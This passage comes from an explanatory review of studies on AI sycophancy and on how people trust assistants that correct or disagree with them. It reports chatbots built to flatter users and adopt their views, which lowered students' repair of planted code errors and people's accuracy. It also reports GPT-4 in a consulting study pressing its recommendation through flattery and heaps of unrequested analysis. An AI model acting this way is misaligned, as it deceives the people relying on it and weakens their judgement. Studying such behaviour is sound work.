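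Sun and Wang randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of a chatbot, all of which opened with a balanced view of self-driving cars. Two versions then gradually shifted to agree with whatever the participant said, while the other two kept giving both benefits and risks. In each pair, one version was warm and complimentary and the other was neutral and detached.

In the sample conversations, the complimentary version that gives way calls a sceptic's suggestion a brilliant perspective and says that research supports it. The neutral version that gives way simply tells an enthusiast that the available data support his observation. The complimentary version that keeps its view tells a worried user that her concern about a crash makes sense, then adds that human error causes most accidents.

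Sun and Wang measured how authentic the chatbot seemed by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how artificial it felt, how insincere it seemed, and how much it was pretending to please them. They reversed the scores so that higher numbers mean more authentic.

| Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Gave way to the user | Kept a balanced view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

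Giving way lowered the complimentary chatbot's authenticity rating by about half a point and raised the neutral chatbot's by slightly less, so it had no overall effect. This interaction between giving way and compliments was statistically significant (p = 0.033) but small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

Compliments probably made people suspicious of agreement. Calling a user's idea brilliant looks like an attempt to please, so when the chatbot also adopts the user's opinion, the user has no reason to think their arguments persuaded it. Of the participants whose chatbot did both, 26 expressed scepticism in their written comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". When a chatbot compliments the user but still brings up the risks, the compliments look more like ordinary politeness.

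The neutral chatbot gave no such warning sign. One man who used the version that shifted towards users' opinions wrote that he didn't think it was agreeing because of its programming, since he was making good points. In the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), Sun comments that shifts of opinion in a neutral tone are much harder to detect. The neutral chatbot that kept its view may have seemed less authentic because it repeated the pros and cons in a flat tone whatever people told it.

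Sun and Wang conclude that users trust a complimentary chatbot less when it gives way and a neutral one more. They report no average trust ratings for the four groups, so they reach this conclusion indirectly, by estimating how much the differences in authenticity affected trust in the chatbot's competence and reliability. On a seven-point scale, the estimated effect of giving way differed by 0.16 points between the complimentary and neutral chatbots. This figure is the sum of the complimentary chatbot's loss and the neutral one's gain, each of which was less than 0.1 points.

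Participants were also less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the chatbot came to agree with them, and Sun and Wang estimate that this raised trust by 0.25 points. The two estimates come from separate statistical models, so their sum is only a rough guide to the net effect. Still, they suggest that the complimentary chatbot could have gained more trust by avoiding an argument than it lost by seeming fake. Participants rated irritation, authenticity and trust in the same questionnaire, so some may have felt less irritated because they already trusted the chatbot.

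Participants barely noticed whether the chatbot gave way. When Sun and Wang asked whether it had adjusted its opinions to match theirs, the average answers were 4.58 out of 7 for the versions that gave way and 4.01 for those that didn't. A 69-year-old man who used the complimentary version that gave way even praised it because its points "pleasantly countered my statements". The versions that kept their view also only presented both sides, which is much milder than telling someone he is wrong.

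Naveed and Fain did not test an assistant that was warm and kept its position. Their objective version gave little praise and kept its position, while both sycophantic versions were warm and gave way, so warmth and giving way changed together. In Sun and Wang's data, the complimentary chatbot that kept a balanced view seemed about as authentic as the neutral one that gave way. Compliments also gave people more of a sense of human contact, which was associated with higher trust. A friendly assistant that disagrees might therefore avoid some of the half-point loss, but neither experiment tested one that did more than mention the other side.

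### Arguing against experts

Yazan and colleagues came closer to varying tone alone, though their assistant did not argue with the user. They recruited 407 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific and asked them to imagine a city planning a flood barrier. Experts had assessed its risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They did both again after chatting with an assistant based on GPT-5.4.

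The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks and that the budget was too high. It had instructions not to recommend a decision or openly disagree with the experts, and it did not know what the participant had decided. It therefore challenged the participant's decision only if she had happened to approve the budget, so she had no reason to take the challenge personally.

Yazan and colleagues gave every participant the same counterarguments but randomly varied their presentation. The warm versions praised the participant's questions and used emojis. The personalised versions explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. Some versions were both warm and personalised, and some were neither.

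Of the 291 people who initially approved the budget, 166 (57%) rejected it after the chat. Only 11 of the 116 who initially rejected it later approved it. The share of approvers who changed their minds ranged from 54% to 60% across the four versions, so neither warmth nor personalisation made a detectable difference. But everyone talked to an assistant, so the experiment didn't measure how many would have changed their minds after reading the same arguments from a person. Yazan and colleagues also instructed the assistant to end its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. And because the scenario has no correct answer, the switches can't count as over-reliance.

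Only one kind of trust predicted who switched. Participants who rated the assistant higher on what Yazan and colleagues call "competent trust" were more likely to end up rejecting the budget. That scale covers whether the assistant is unbiased, honest and has integrity, so it mostly measures moral trust. "Emotional trust", meaning how secure and comfortable people felt relying on the assistant, did not detectably predict the decision. But participants rated their trust after deciding, so taking the assistant's side may have led them to rate it as more honest.

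Trust and reliance also diverged among people who said they knew a lot about AI. They rated the assistant as less honest than other participants did but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test: these participants may have overrated their ability to judge the assistant's arguments, or they may have followed its advice without thinking highly of it.

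Warmth had no detectable effect on either kind of trust. The neutral assistant, however, lowered confidence in the experts by about 11 points, compared with 4 each for the warm and personalised versions and 8 for the version with both features. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the neutral assistant may have seemed cold but competent, and that praise or personalisation alone may have looked like an attempt to persuade. The warm and personalised answers were also easier to read, and the personalised ones were about 21 words longer, so warmth and personalisation were not the only differences between the versions.

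If adding praise and emojis does not increase trust, removing praise seems less likely to explain why people trusted the objective version less in Naveed and Fain's study. But the flood assistant contradicted experts the participants had never met, and compliments might matter more when an assistant contradicts the person it is talking to.

### Criticism of a draft

The email study by Naveed and Fain is closer to office work than any of these discussions. Participants wrote to an online shop that had sent the wrong headphones and to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each first draft without help, in a text box that blocked copying, and then had to get at least two rounds of feedback from the chatbot before submitting a final draft. All four versions of the chatbot could comment on the draft but not rewrite it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, scored every draft from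 0 to 5 with no information about which version of the chatbot the writer had used or whether the draft was first or final.

The emails improved by 0.30 points on average. The gains ranged from 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic version to 0.34 with the objective one, but the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for the quality of the first draft, the final emails written with the objective version were 0.03 points better than those written with the baseline (95% interval −0.13 to 0.18). The more critical feedback is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit, at least for these two emails.

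The objective version seemed to get people to write more. They added about 15 words to each email, compared with 9 for the baseline and 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, though only the difference from the soft-sycophantic version was statistically clear. An office that judged the chatbot by how much its staff revised would rate the objective version highest, even though the extra words did not make the emails detectably better.

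The task may have been too easy to show how much criticism can help. Naveed and Fain adapted it from practice material for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but 86% of the participants had English as their language and 64% rated their own writing as advanced. A competent complaint about headphones has few faults to correct. The analyst's memo, however, has an error that would change the board's decision, and pointing it out would help far more than adding a few sentences.

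The objective version may not have been very critical either. In a benchmark test, its feedback on a piece of work became more positive in 64% of cases when the user said she had written it, compared with about 80% for the other versions.

The half-point drop in trust that Naveed and Fain report comes from the policy discussions, which were about plastics and the working week. They do not report trust ratings for the emails, where the chatbot criticised people's own writing. The drop could be larger for drafts if criticism hurts people's pride. It could also be smaller, because participants revising emails had to ask for feedback, whereas nobody in the policy discussions had asked the chatbot to criticise their opinions.

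About three-fifths of the participants in each of the two studies had full- or part-time jobs, so some of them probably write and analyse for a living. But their task in the study was to write complaint emails about headphones they had not ordered, and nobody would receive the emails. They also spent only six to twenty minutes on the whole task, so they had no chance to find out whether an objection had been worth listening to.

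## Correction when the answer can be checked

A user who resents a correction may think better of the assistant once she finds out it was right. If so, pushback should reduce trust less when people can check the answer than it does on topics like plastics or the four-day week, where nobody learns who was right. Four experiments are relevant to this idea, though in some, participants learned much less about whether the assistant was right than in others.

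### A chatbot that agreed with everything

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 Prolific participants three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. Half used the standard ChatGPT of the time, and the other half used a custom version instructed to enthusiastically affirm whatever users believed and never correct them. Carro does not say whether she assigned participants to the groups at random.

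For each question, participants gave their own answer and later a final one. In between, they had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could choose whether to on the other two. Carro counted people as trusting the chatbot if they asked it the question and submitted the answer it supported. With standard ChatGPT, 47 of the 50 participants (94%) did this on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 (58%) with the sycophantic version.

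These two figures measure slightly different things. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed each participant's first answer, so following it meant submitting that answer again. People who ignored it would probably have done the same, so following it required very little trust. Of the 16 people who followed it throughout without ever seeing the correct answers, 15 said afterwards that it was neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 gave its repeated agreement with them as the reason.

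Participants had two ways of noticing that something was wrong. Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question. The flattery was so exaggerated that many people recognised it as abnormal and blamed the custom chatbot or the prompt they had been told to enter. Carro acknowledges she can't tell whether the chatbot's tone or its false agreement put participants off.

Participants also completed a trust questionnaire before and after the task. Trust in the sycophantic chatbot fell significantly among participants who saw the correct answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). Trust in standard ChatGPT rose whether or not participants saw the answers. All these changes were smaller than one point on a five-point scale.

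The ratings suggest that finding out the answer matters. But Carro did not test whether the two sycophantic subgroups differed, and with about 25 people in each, the gap could be due to chance. Seeing the answers also had little effect on behaviour: 13 of the people who saw them followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, compared with 16 of those who didn't. Carro concludes that people distrusted the chatbot whether or not they could verify its answers, which fits their comments better than their ratings.

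Carro rejected the work of another 70 participants. Some had not followed the instructions, but in other cases the sycophantic chatbot had malfunctioned by prioritizing accuracy over agreement. Excluding people because of what their chatbot did can make two groups differ even if they started out alike. Carro doesn't report how many final answers were right or how often standard ChatGPT corrected anyone, so the experiment provides more evidence about the harm of never pushing back than about the effect of a correction.

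### Novices who missed the difference

The sycophancy in *Invisible Saboteurs* was much harder to spot. The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave them two programs to repair, one that predicted who earns a high income and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and could run their changes to see how well it then performed.

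Every student used two versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, one for each program, and the researchers varied the order of the versions and which program each was paired with. Before the chatbot replied, another model compared the student's message with the list of planted errors and noted any misconceptions. Both versions received these notes, but only the sycophantic version had instructions to support the student's beliefs. The corrective version usually corrected the misconceptions. In a sample reply, it was friendly as well as critical, calling the student's idea great before correcting it.

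Students did far better with the corrective version. The researchers scored each repaired program on new data, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective version and 5% with the sycophantic one. The sycophantic result was not detectably better than leaving the program alone.

The researchers also classified what students did at each step. Students using the sycophantic version spent 47% of their working time relying on it when its advice was unhelpful, compared with 3% for students using the corrective version. These figures measure time rather than decisions, so they aren't comparable with the usual over-reliance rate. One student asked a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code, and spent several exchanges trying to make it run. "When I don't know, I just follow the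 chatbot," the student said afterwards.

The researchers tracked misconceptions by asking students, before and after each task, how sure they were that each of 12 statements about the program was true or false. When students started with a wrong belief, the corrective version moved them towards the truth, while the sycophantic version had no detectable effect. The number of statements students got right did not differ detectably between the versions, so the corrections mainly changed how sure students were. The harm from sycophancy seemed much smaller among students who used chatbots often.

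Even so, students gave the two versions similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. In the interviews, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference, and five mentioned only differences such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Seven described something like sycophancy. Others blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the sycophantic version had gone badly because they had asked poor questions.

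Students felt that they had improved the program more with the corrective version, that they had been more engaged, and that it had helped them consider other ideas, but they did not conclude that it was more reliable. With 24 students, the researchers expected to detect differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so they may have missed a smaller rise or fall in trust.

One student trusted the corrective version less because of a correction that was right. The student believed that the income program could not be overfitting (memorising its examples instead of learning a general pattern) because it used only six pieces of information about each person. The chatbot said that the program was overfitting and suggested code to fix it. The student never ran the code, which would probably have shown who was right, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had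 blamed overfitting.

### Thirty decisions, most with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether sycophantic advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. They recruited 1,510 Americans through Prolific and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists had used before. Participants might split $1,000 between savings and shares, estimate somebody's tax bill, or decide how much money to send to a stranger. Seven of the decisions had a correct answer, and most could affect how much participants were paid.

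After reading about a decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann then randomly assigned them to decide alone, to chat first with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to chat with a more sycophantic one. Everyone went through all three conditions over the ten decisions. The researchers also randomly chose whether the chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The more sycophantic version had one extra line in its prompt, an instruction to help people feel confident about their leaning and their reasons.

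The ordinary chatbot already tended to agree with people and flatter them. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported what they were inclined to do, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. But it also raised points on the other side. When one participant was leaning towards signing up for many tedious counting jobs at 25 cents each, the ordinary chatbot warned that the work might drag and calculated that 20 jobs would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5. The participant signed up for ten jobs.

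Talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions and found that the chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. By contrast, 82% of the 249 experts they surveyed had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. The more sycophantic version cancelled most of the narrowing, leaving the gap roughly where it was when people decided alone.

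On the seven tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than when they decided alone. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the statistical controls, which was not clearly different from the ordinary chatbot's effect. On the other 23 tasks, both versions made people more certain that they had chosen well, and the more sycophantic one had the larger effect.

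After each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants how useful and how enjoyable it had been, on scales from 1 to 5, and whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later decision. They did not measure trust. For a random 1% of participants, one of their chatbot choices took effect, which gave everybody a small reason to answer honestly. Participants knew that chatbots might differ in style but not which version they had just used.

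People slightly preferred the ordinary version to the more sycophantic one. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, compared with an average of 65%. These differences hardly matter, and the last could be due to chance. But the experiment included about 10,000 chats, enough to rule out any sizeable preference for more sycophancy. The 95% interval for the difference in wanting the chatbot again runs from about three percentage points lower to almost exactly zero. The choice of model had a larger effect, with people five or six percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o.

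Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the objective version less than the baseline, but that version was less agreeable than usual. Conlon and Schwardmann only made a chatbot more agreeable than usual, so their results are compatible with that drop in trust. Extra flattery had no benefit in either study. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already offer about as much validation as people want, which leaves open whether anyone would choose a chatbot that contradicts them.

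How preference was measured may also have favoured the less sycophantic version. Someone with money at stake has a reason to value useful advice over pleasant company, especially when choosing a chatbot for another decision, while a participant discussing plastics loses nothing by preferring the nicer chatbot. But people who asked for a different chatbot may just have been curious about it, which would make the choices a noisier measure than the ratings. Better results can't explain the preference directly, because participants rated each chat before learning how well they had done.

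### Correcting an adviser in front of a client

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, examined whom clients trust when a professional uses AI to check their advice and the AI catches a mistake. They recruited 157 people through Prolific to play a student planning next year's courses with a human adviser. Participants clicked through prepared messages, so the experiment did not test any particular language model.

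Kim and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of six groups. In three, the adviser failed to notice that the student had picked a course the rules didn't allow. Depending on the group, she then found the problem herself in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. The other three groups had the same arrangements but no mistake. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check the rules for themselves.

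The adviser lost trust when she made a mistake, even though she or the AI always put it right. Participants thought her less expert, less honest and less well-meaning than an adviser who had made no mistake. When no AI was involved, they gave her an average of 64 out of 100 for trustworthiness if she had made a mistake and 85 if she hadn't. They were also less willing to use her again:

| Willingness to use the adviser again (1 to 7) | No mistake | Mistake |
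|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| AI checks when the adviser asks | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

Trust in the AI assistant did not differ detectably between people who had watched it catch a mistake and people for whom it had found nothing wrong. On two of three questions, participants also gave lower ratings to the adviser and the AI as a team after a mistake. The adviser seemed to lose less trust in the groups with AI, and least where the AI checked automatically, but these differences could be due to chance.

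Kim and colleagues suggest that a visible correction shows clients that the process can recover from a mistake, but also that the adviser needed help. The analyst could face the same problem if her assistant pointed out the forty shops in front of the board. She would look careless, and the board might not think better of the assistant.

The claim that the AI gained nothing is uncertain because the study was small. With only 109 participants in groups with an AI assistant, Kim and colleagues had a 73% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, or roughly 0.6 to 0.8 points on their seven-point questions. If catching the mistake had raised trust in the AI by 0.3 standard deviations, they would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase. Comparisons between single groups are even less reliable because each group had between 22 and 29 people.

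Kim and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without a given effect. The data favoured the model in which trust in the AI did not depend on whether the adviser asked for the check or the AI ran it automatically, by a factor of about five to seven, which is moderate evidence of no effect. But they report no Bayes factor for whether catching a mistake raises trust in the AI, so on that question they can say only that they did not find a difference.

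The scenario may also have given participants little reason to revise their opinion of the AI. The AI never made a mistake, and participants didn't see how it reached its conclusions or how confident it was. If they assumed from the start that software can check a timetable against a list of rules, they learned nothing new about the AI when it did.

### Does seeing the right answer help?

To test whether pushback lowers trust less when people can see that it was right, an experiment would have to randomly vary both whether the assistant corrects people and whether they learn the answer. None of these experiments did both while measuring trust. Carro came closest by showing only some participants the correct answers, but she compared standard ChatGPT with an exaggeratedly flattering chatbot, and her participants' ratings fit the idea that seeing the answer reduces the loss of trust better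 than their comments do.

*Invisible Saboteurs* suggests why being able to check an answer might not be enough for a correction to raise trust. The students could see how well their programs performed, and the corrections didn't detectably lower their trust in the chatbot. But the corrections didn't raise it either, partly because students attributed their results to the quality of their own questions. To gain trust from a correction, a user has to try the advice, see that it worked and credit the assistant, and the student who refused to believe in overfitting never tried it.

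In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people slightly preferred the chatbot that raised more opposing points, even though they did not yet know how their decisions had turned out. So people do not seem to need proof that mild pushback was right before they accept it. Another explanation, then, may be that a friendly correction reduces trust only a little, whether or not anyone can check it. The objective version in Naveed and Fain's study was blunt and discussed questions without a correct answer, and either feature might explain its lower ratings.

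There is better evidence that learning the correct answer affects how much people rely on an assistant. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model's record had a clear effect only on students who had learned the correct answers. Learning the answers should therefore increase reliance on an assistant whose objections are usually right and reduce reliance on one whose objections are usually wrong.

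### Justified and mistaken pushback

When a question has a correct answer, pushback is justified if the user is wrong and the objection is right, and mistaken if the user is right. With a forecast, it makes more sense to judge the objection by the evidence available at the time, since a good warning against forecasting 8% growth is still good even if sales happen to rise by 8%.

Nearly all the corrections in these experiments were justified. The AI in Kim and colleagues' study was right every time, and the chatbot in *Invisible Saboteurs* worked from notes based on an answer key. The finding that corrections reduce trust only slightly therefore applies to assistants that rarely correct people without good reason. An assistant used at work has no answer key and will sometimes correct people who are right.

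How often this happens depends on the user as well as the assistant. Suppose an assistant objects to 80% of a user's wrong statements and 10% of her right ones. The table uses these invented numbers to show what a beginner and an expert would each see after making 200 statements.

| | Beginner (40 wrong, 160 right) | Expert (10 wrong, 190 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Justified objections | 32 | 8 |
| Mistaken objections | 16 | 19 |
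| Share of objections that are mistaken | 33% | 70% |

A beginner who checks every objection will find that the assistant is usually right, while an expert will find that it is usually wrong. Checking could therefore raise the beginner's trust and lower the expert's, although both use the same assistant. The expert might still be better off keeping the assistant. If one of the eight justified objections concerns the forty shops, that objection alone could easily be worth the trouble of dismissing 19 unjustified ones.

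The developer could also make the assistant object only when it is more certain. Suppose it then objects to 60% of wrong statements and 2% of right ones. The expert would see about ten objections instead of 27, and only about four of them would be mistaken. But the assistant would miss four of her ten errors instead of two.

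## How professionals respond when an AI system disagrees

Experts at work might respond to an objection differently from crowdworkers, but apart from the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study, few participants so far were making judgments in their own occupation. How much a study of professionals can prove depends on its design. In a field experiment, researchers randomise something while people do their jobs. In a randomised task, professionals do an exercise that the researchers designed. In log analysis, researchers examine records of what people did without assigning them to anything, and in interviews, they ask people about their work.

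Field experiments on disagreement are rare, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), itself a field experiment in US college admissions, explains why. To test how admissions officers react to a low prediction, a researcher would normally have to give some applicants low predictions at random, which would deliberately harm them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from records of ordinary decisions or from laboratory tasks with much less at stake.

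### Overruling a loan algorithm

The strongest evidence on real decisions comes from lending. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang et al., 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications. For each application, the evaluator made a decision alone, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then made a final decision. The experiment had four conditions, which varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale.

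The "disagreement" in the title refers to evaluators rejecting the algorithm's recommendation. The recommendation did sometimes contradict a decision the evaluator had just made, which is a mild form of disagreement. But it was a judgement about the loan, not a reply to the evaluator, and it contained no criticism of her reasoning or request to reconsider.

The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases where evaluators corrected its mistakes. When evaluators overruled it too often, their decisions got worse.

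Suppose an algorithm gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no loan decisions right. Overruling a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision and overruling a right one removes one, so an evaluator improves on the algorithm only if more than half of the recommendations she overrules are wrong. If she overrules 100 at random, she will fix about 10 mistakes and make about 90 new ones, leaving about 820 correct decisions. If 60 of the 100 are wrong, she will end up with 920.

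Correct recommendations outnumber mistakes nine to one in this example, so any warning sign she uses must be more than nine times as common among the mistakes as among the correct recommendations. The ratio must be even higher when she wants to approve a loan the algorithm would reject, because a default usually costs a lender more than a lost customer.

Inconsistencies within the algorithm's own output helped evaluators most. For instance, it might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record among its main reasons. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to reject recommendations with such contradictions, and that the contradictions helped them reject recommendations when they should. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement but did not improve the results.

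That second finding is a problem for professionals who judge a system by whether it agrees with them. An evaluator who thinks less of the algorithm because it weighs income differently than she does is relying on agreement, which did not lead to better decisions in this study. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the four conditions, however, because Wang and colleagues did not randomly assign evaluators to disagree, so cases with contradictory rationales may also have differed in other ways.

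ASU News reports that loan officers did better when "encouraged to critically evaluate" the recommendations. When the interviewer asks how the researchers encouraged this, Lu mentions showing the officers the algorithm's reasons but no instruction or training. He says that seeing the reasons made evaluators overrule the algorithm more selectively and effectively, but not much more often. He adds that the human–algorithm teams rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

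Lu's own research summary, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, is less favourable to showing the algorithm's reasons. Seeing the rationale increased the benefit of working with the algorithm when evaluators had plenty of information about the applicant, but reduced it when they had little. Perhaps those with little information had nothing to check the rationale against.

A second experiment fits this explanation. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Yingjie Zhang (2025) worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied similar features. Evaluators did not improve on the machine when they had only a large volume of information or only machine explanations, but when they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate. Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking, in which evaluators connected newly noticed details with others they had overlooked.

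If the analyst's assistant tells her only that 8% is too high, she has to rely on its reputation to decide whether to believe it. She can check the objection herself if the assistant names the forty openings and she has the list of shops. The lending studies suggest that a reason is most useful to professionals who have enough information to test it.

These findings don't show whether the analyst would then trust the assistant more. Neither the abstract of *The Power of Disagreement* nor Lu's summary mentions a measure of trust; both report decisions and their quality. An evaluator who rejects one recommendation because its reasons make no sense may still trust the algorithm on later applications.

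### Knowledge the system lacks

Professionals often reject advice because they have information that the system lacks. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied the records of a company that lends to small businesses, where officers make the final decision after seeing an AI model's recommendation. They report that officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft information", such as impressions of the owner that don't fit into a form. Officers added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's.

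This evidence comes from logs rather than an experiment, so officers who gathered more soft information may have been better at the job in general. But it suggests two different reasons for overruling a machine. One officer may have visited the shop and seen that it was busy, while another may want a bonus for approving loans. Both would look the same in a log that records only the rejected recommendation.

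In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) report an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did. The predictions may still have helped on some cases and hurt on others, which the average would conceal.

*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview of 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, describes two field experiments on people with practical knowledge of their work. In one, Kesavan and colleagues found that a US car parts chain made 4.92% more profit on average when people could adjust the forecasts used by its stock-ordering algorithm. The adjustments helped most with products that had high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

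Liu and colleagues studied ride-hailing drivers who received recommendations about where to go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that contradicted their own experience of a place at that time of day, or that went against what other drivers were doing. Driving isn't knowledge work, but these were decisions the drivers made every day for a living. Lu and Yin saw a similar reaction in crowdworkers.

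The editors discuss the drivers under the heading of "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to avoid algorithms even when they perform better. But a driver who ignores a recommendation to wait at a station where he never finds passengers may be right. Before calling his choice aversion, researchers would have to check whether he would have earned more at the station.

Professionals can also overestimate what they know. The same introduction describes an online experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which 754 managers could leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. After learning how well their own hiring decisions had turned out, 50% chose the algorithm, compared with 34% without that feedback. In the worked example with Bayes' rule, a user who overrates her own accuracy will wrongly conclude that a good assistant is poor. Telling her how often she is right could therefore do more to correct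 her trust in the assistant than making its objections more polite.

### Asking for a challenge and trusting agreement

In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 knowledge workers at a global technology company about a tool that, unlike these systems, talked to its users. They chose the participants from 44 volunteers to cover a range of jobs, including software engineering, design, data science and compliance. Almost all the participants worked in the UK, and each interview took about 83 minutes.

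In interviews held in July and August 2024, participants typed in a problem from their own work and discussed it with four agents, all copies of the language model GPT-4. One played a designer, one an engineer and one a machine-learning researcher, and the fourth, called Sage, summarised the conversation.

Participants said they valued colleagues who challenged them. A researcher called being challenged essential to learning and said it "is not an attack". A data scientist said that hearing from people who thought like her gave her validation but no new insight. Several wanted AI to challenge them too but doubted it would. One designer wondered about the tool, "would it ever go like that's a bad idea?"

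Yet participants trusted the tool most when it proposed something they were already considering. One software developer wanted to help people discover the features of a keyboard add-on, and the designer agent suggested interactive walkthroughs. The developer said the ideas were good and that a teammate had proposed something similar. When the tool suggested unfamiliar solutions, participants wanted links to sources or an explanation of why it had chosen one option over another.

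Adavi and colleagues write that participants did not accept contrasting views from the tool as useful or trusted pushback. But the agents had instructions to build on each other's replies, like improvising actors who answer "yes, and...". Adavi and colleagues acknowledge that this kept disagreement to a minimum, both among the agents and with the participants. The study is therefore weak evidence that professionals who say they want pushback distrust it when they get it.

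An unfamiliar suggestion also differs from an objection. If the analyst asks how to present her forecast and the assistant proposes a type of chart she has never seen, she may want an example before she uses it, but the assistant hasn't told her that anything in the memo is wrong. So the study shows how 18 people responded to new ideas from an agreeable tool and what they imagined wanting from a challenging one.

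The interviews suggest why professionals might accept a challenge from a colleague more easily than the same challenge from a machine. Participants knew their colleagues' past work and the context they shared. One data scientist said she assumed her colleagues meant well and could guess what they valued, but she could not see the prompts or training data that shaped a model's answer. Briggs and Wasylyshyn's warehouse robot avoided this problem of judging motives by giving its reason in one sentence.

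Participants also described when they would like to be challenged. A software developer at a company with strict security reviews wanted to show the tool her plan first so she could prepare for the reviewers' questions instead of "getting hounded" in the meeting. That would keep the criticism private and spare her the loss of trust that the adviser suffered in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

Another participant worried that if agents talked to each other like people, she would be encouraged to trust claims she had no time to check. Agents that build on one another's replies can seem to offer independent opinions even when they all come from the same model, so in Lu and Yin's terms, their agreement should count for very little.

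The sample was unusual because the company makes generative AI products for office work and every participant already used such tools in their job. They may have known more about the tools' weaknesses than most office workers do. The interviews also can't show whether participants would have kept using an assistant that often told them their plans were bad.

### When the assistant defends its own answer

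Consultants at Boston Consulting Group met resistance from an AI model only after they questioned its work. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. The consultants used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers used the logs to classify the rhetorical tactics in the model's replies.

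When consultants asked the model to justify its recommendation, it tended to produce more supporting statistics. If they pressed it, it produced apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but its conclusion did not change. Further questions brought a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. One reply contained an apology for the confusion, followed by a statement that the consultant didn't seem to have supplied any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, warns that so much unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgement.

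Published accounts give different sample sizes. Walsh reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you*, a less reliable source, also gives 244 and adds that they made 132 attempts to validate the model's output. The numbers would be consistent if 244 people did the task and 72 of them challenged the model. In that case, about 70% would never have challenged it, and those who did would have averaged fewer than two of the 132 attempts each.

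The consultants who challenged the model chose to do so, perhaps because they had received worse answers or were more sceptical to begin with. Because the study had no random assignment, it shows what happened after a challenge, but not how consultants would have reacted to a different response. Walsh quotes Randazzo saying that people are persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but doesn't report how many did or give any trust ratings.

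Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, raises further objections. He points out that the model was OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, and he doubts the task had a correct answer. If it had none, the model was not necessarily defending a mistake when it kept recommending the same brand. He also argues that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally defend it, as a business student might when a professor questions her analysis.

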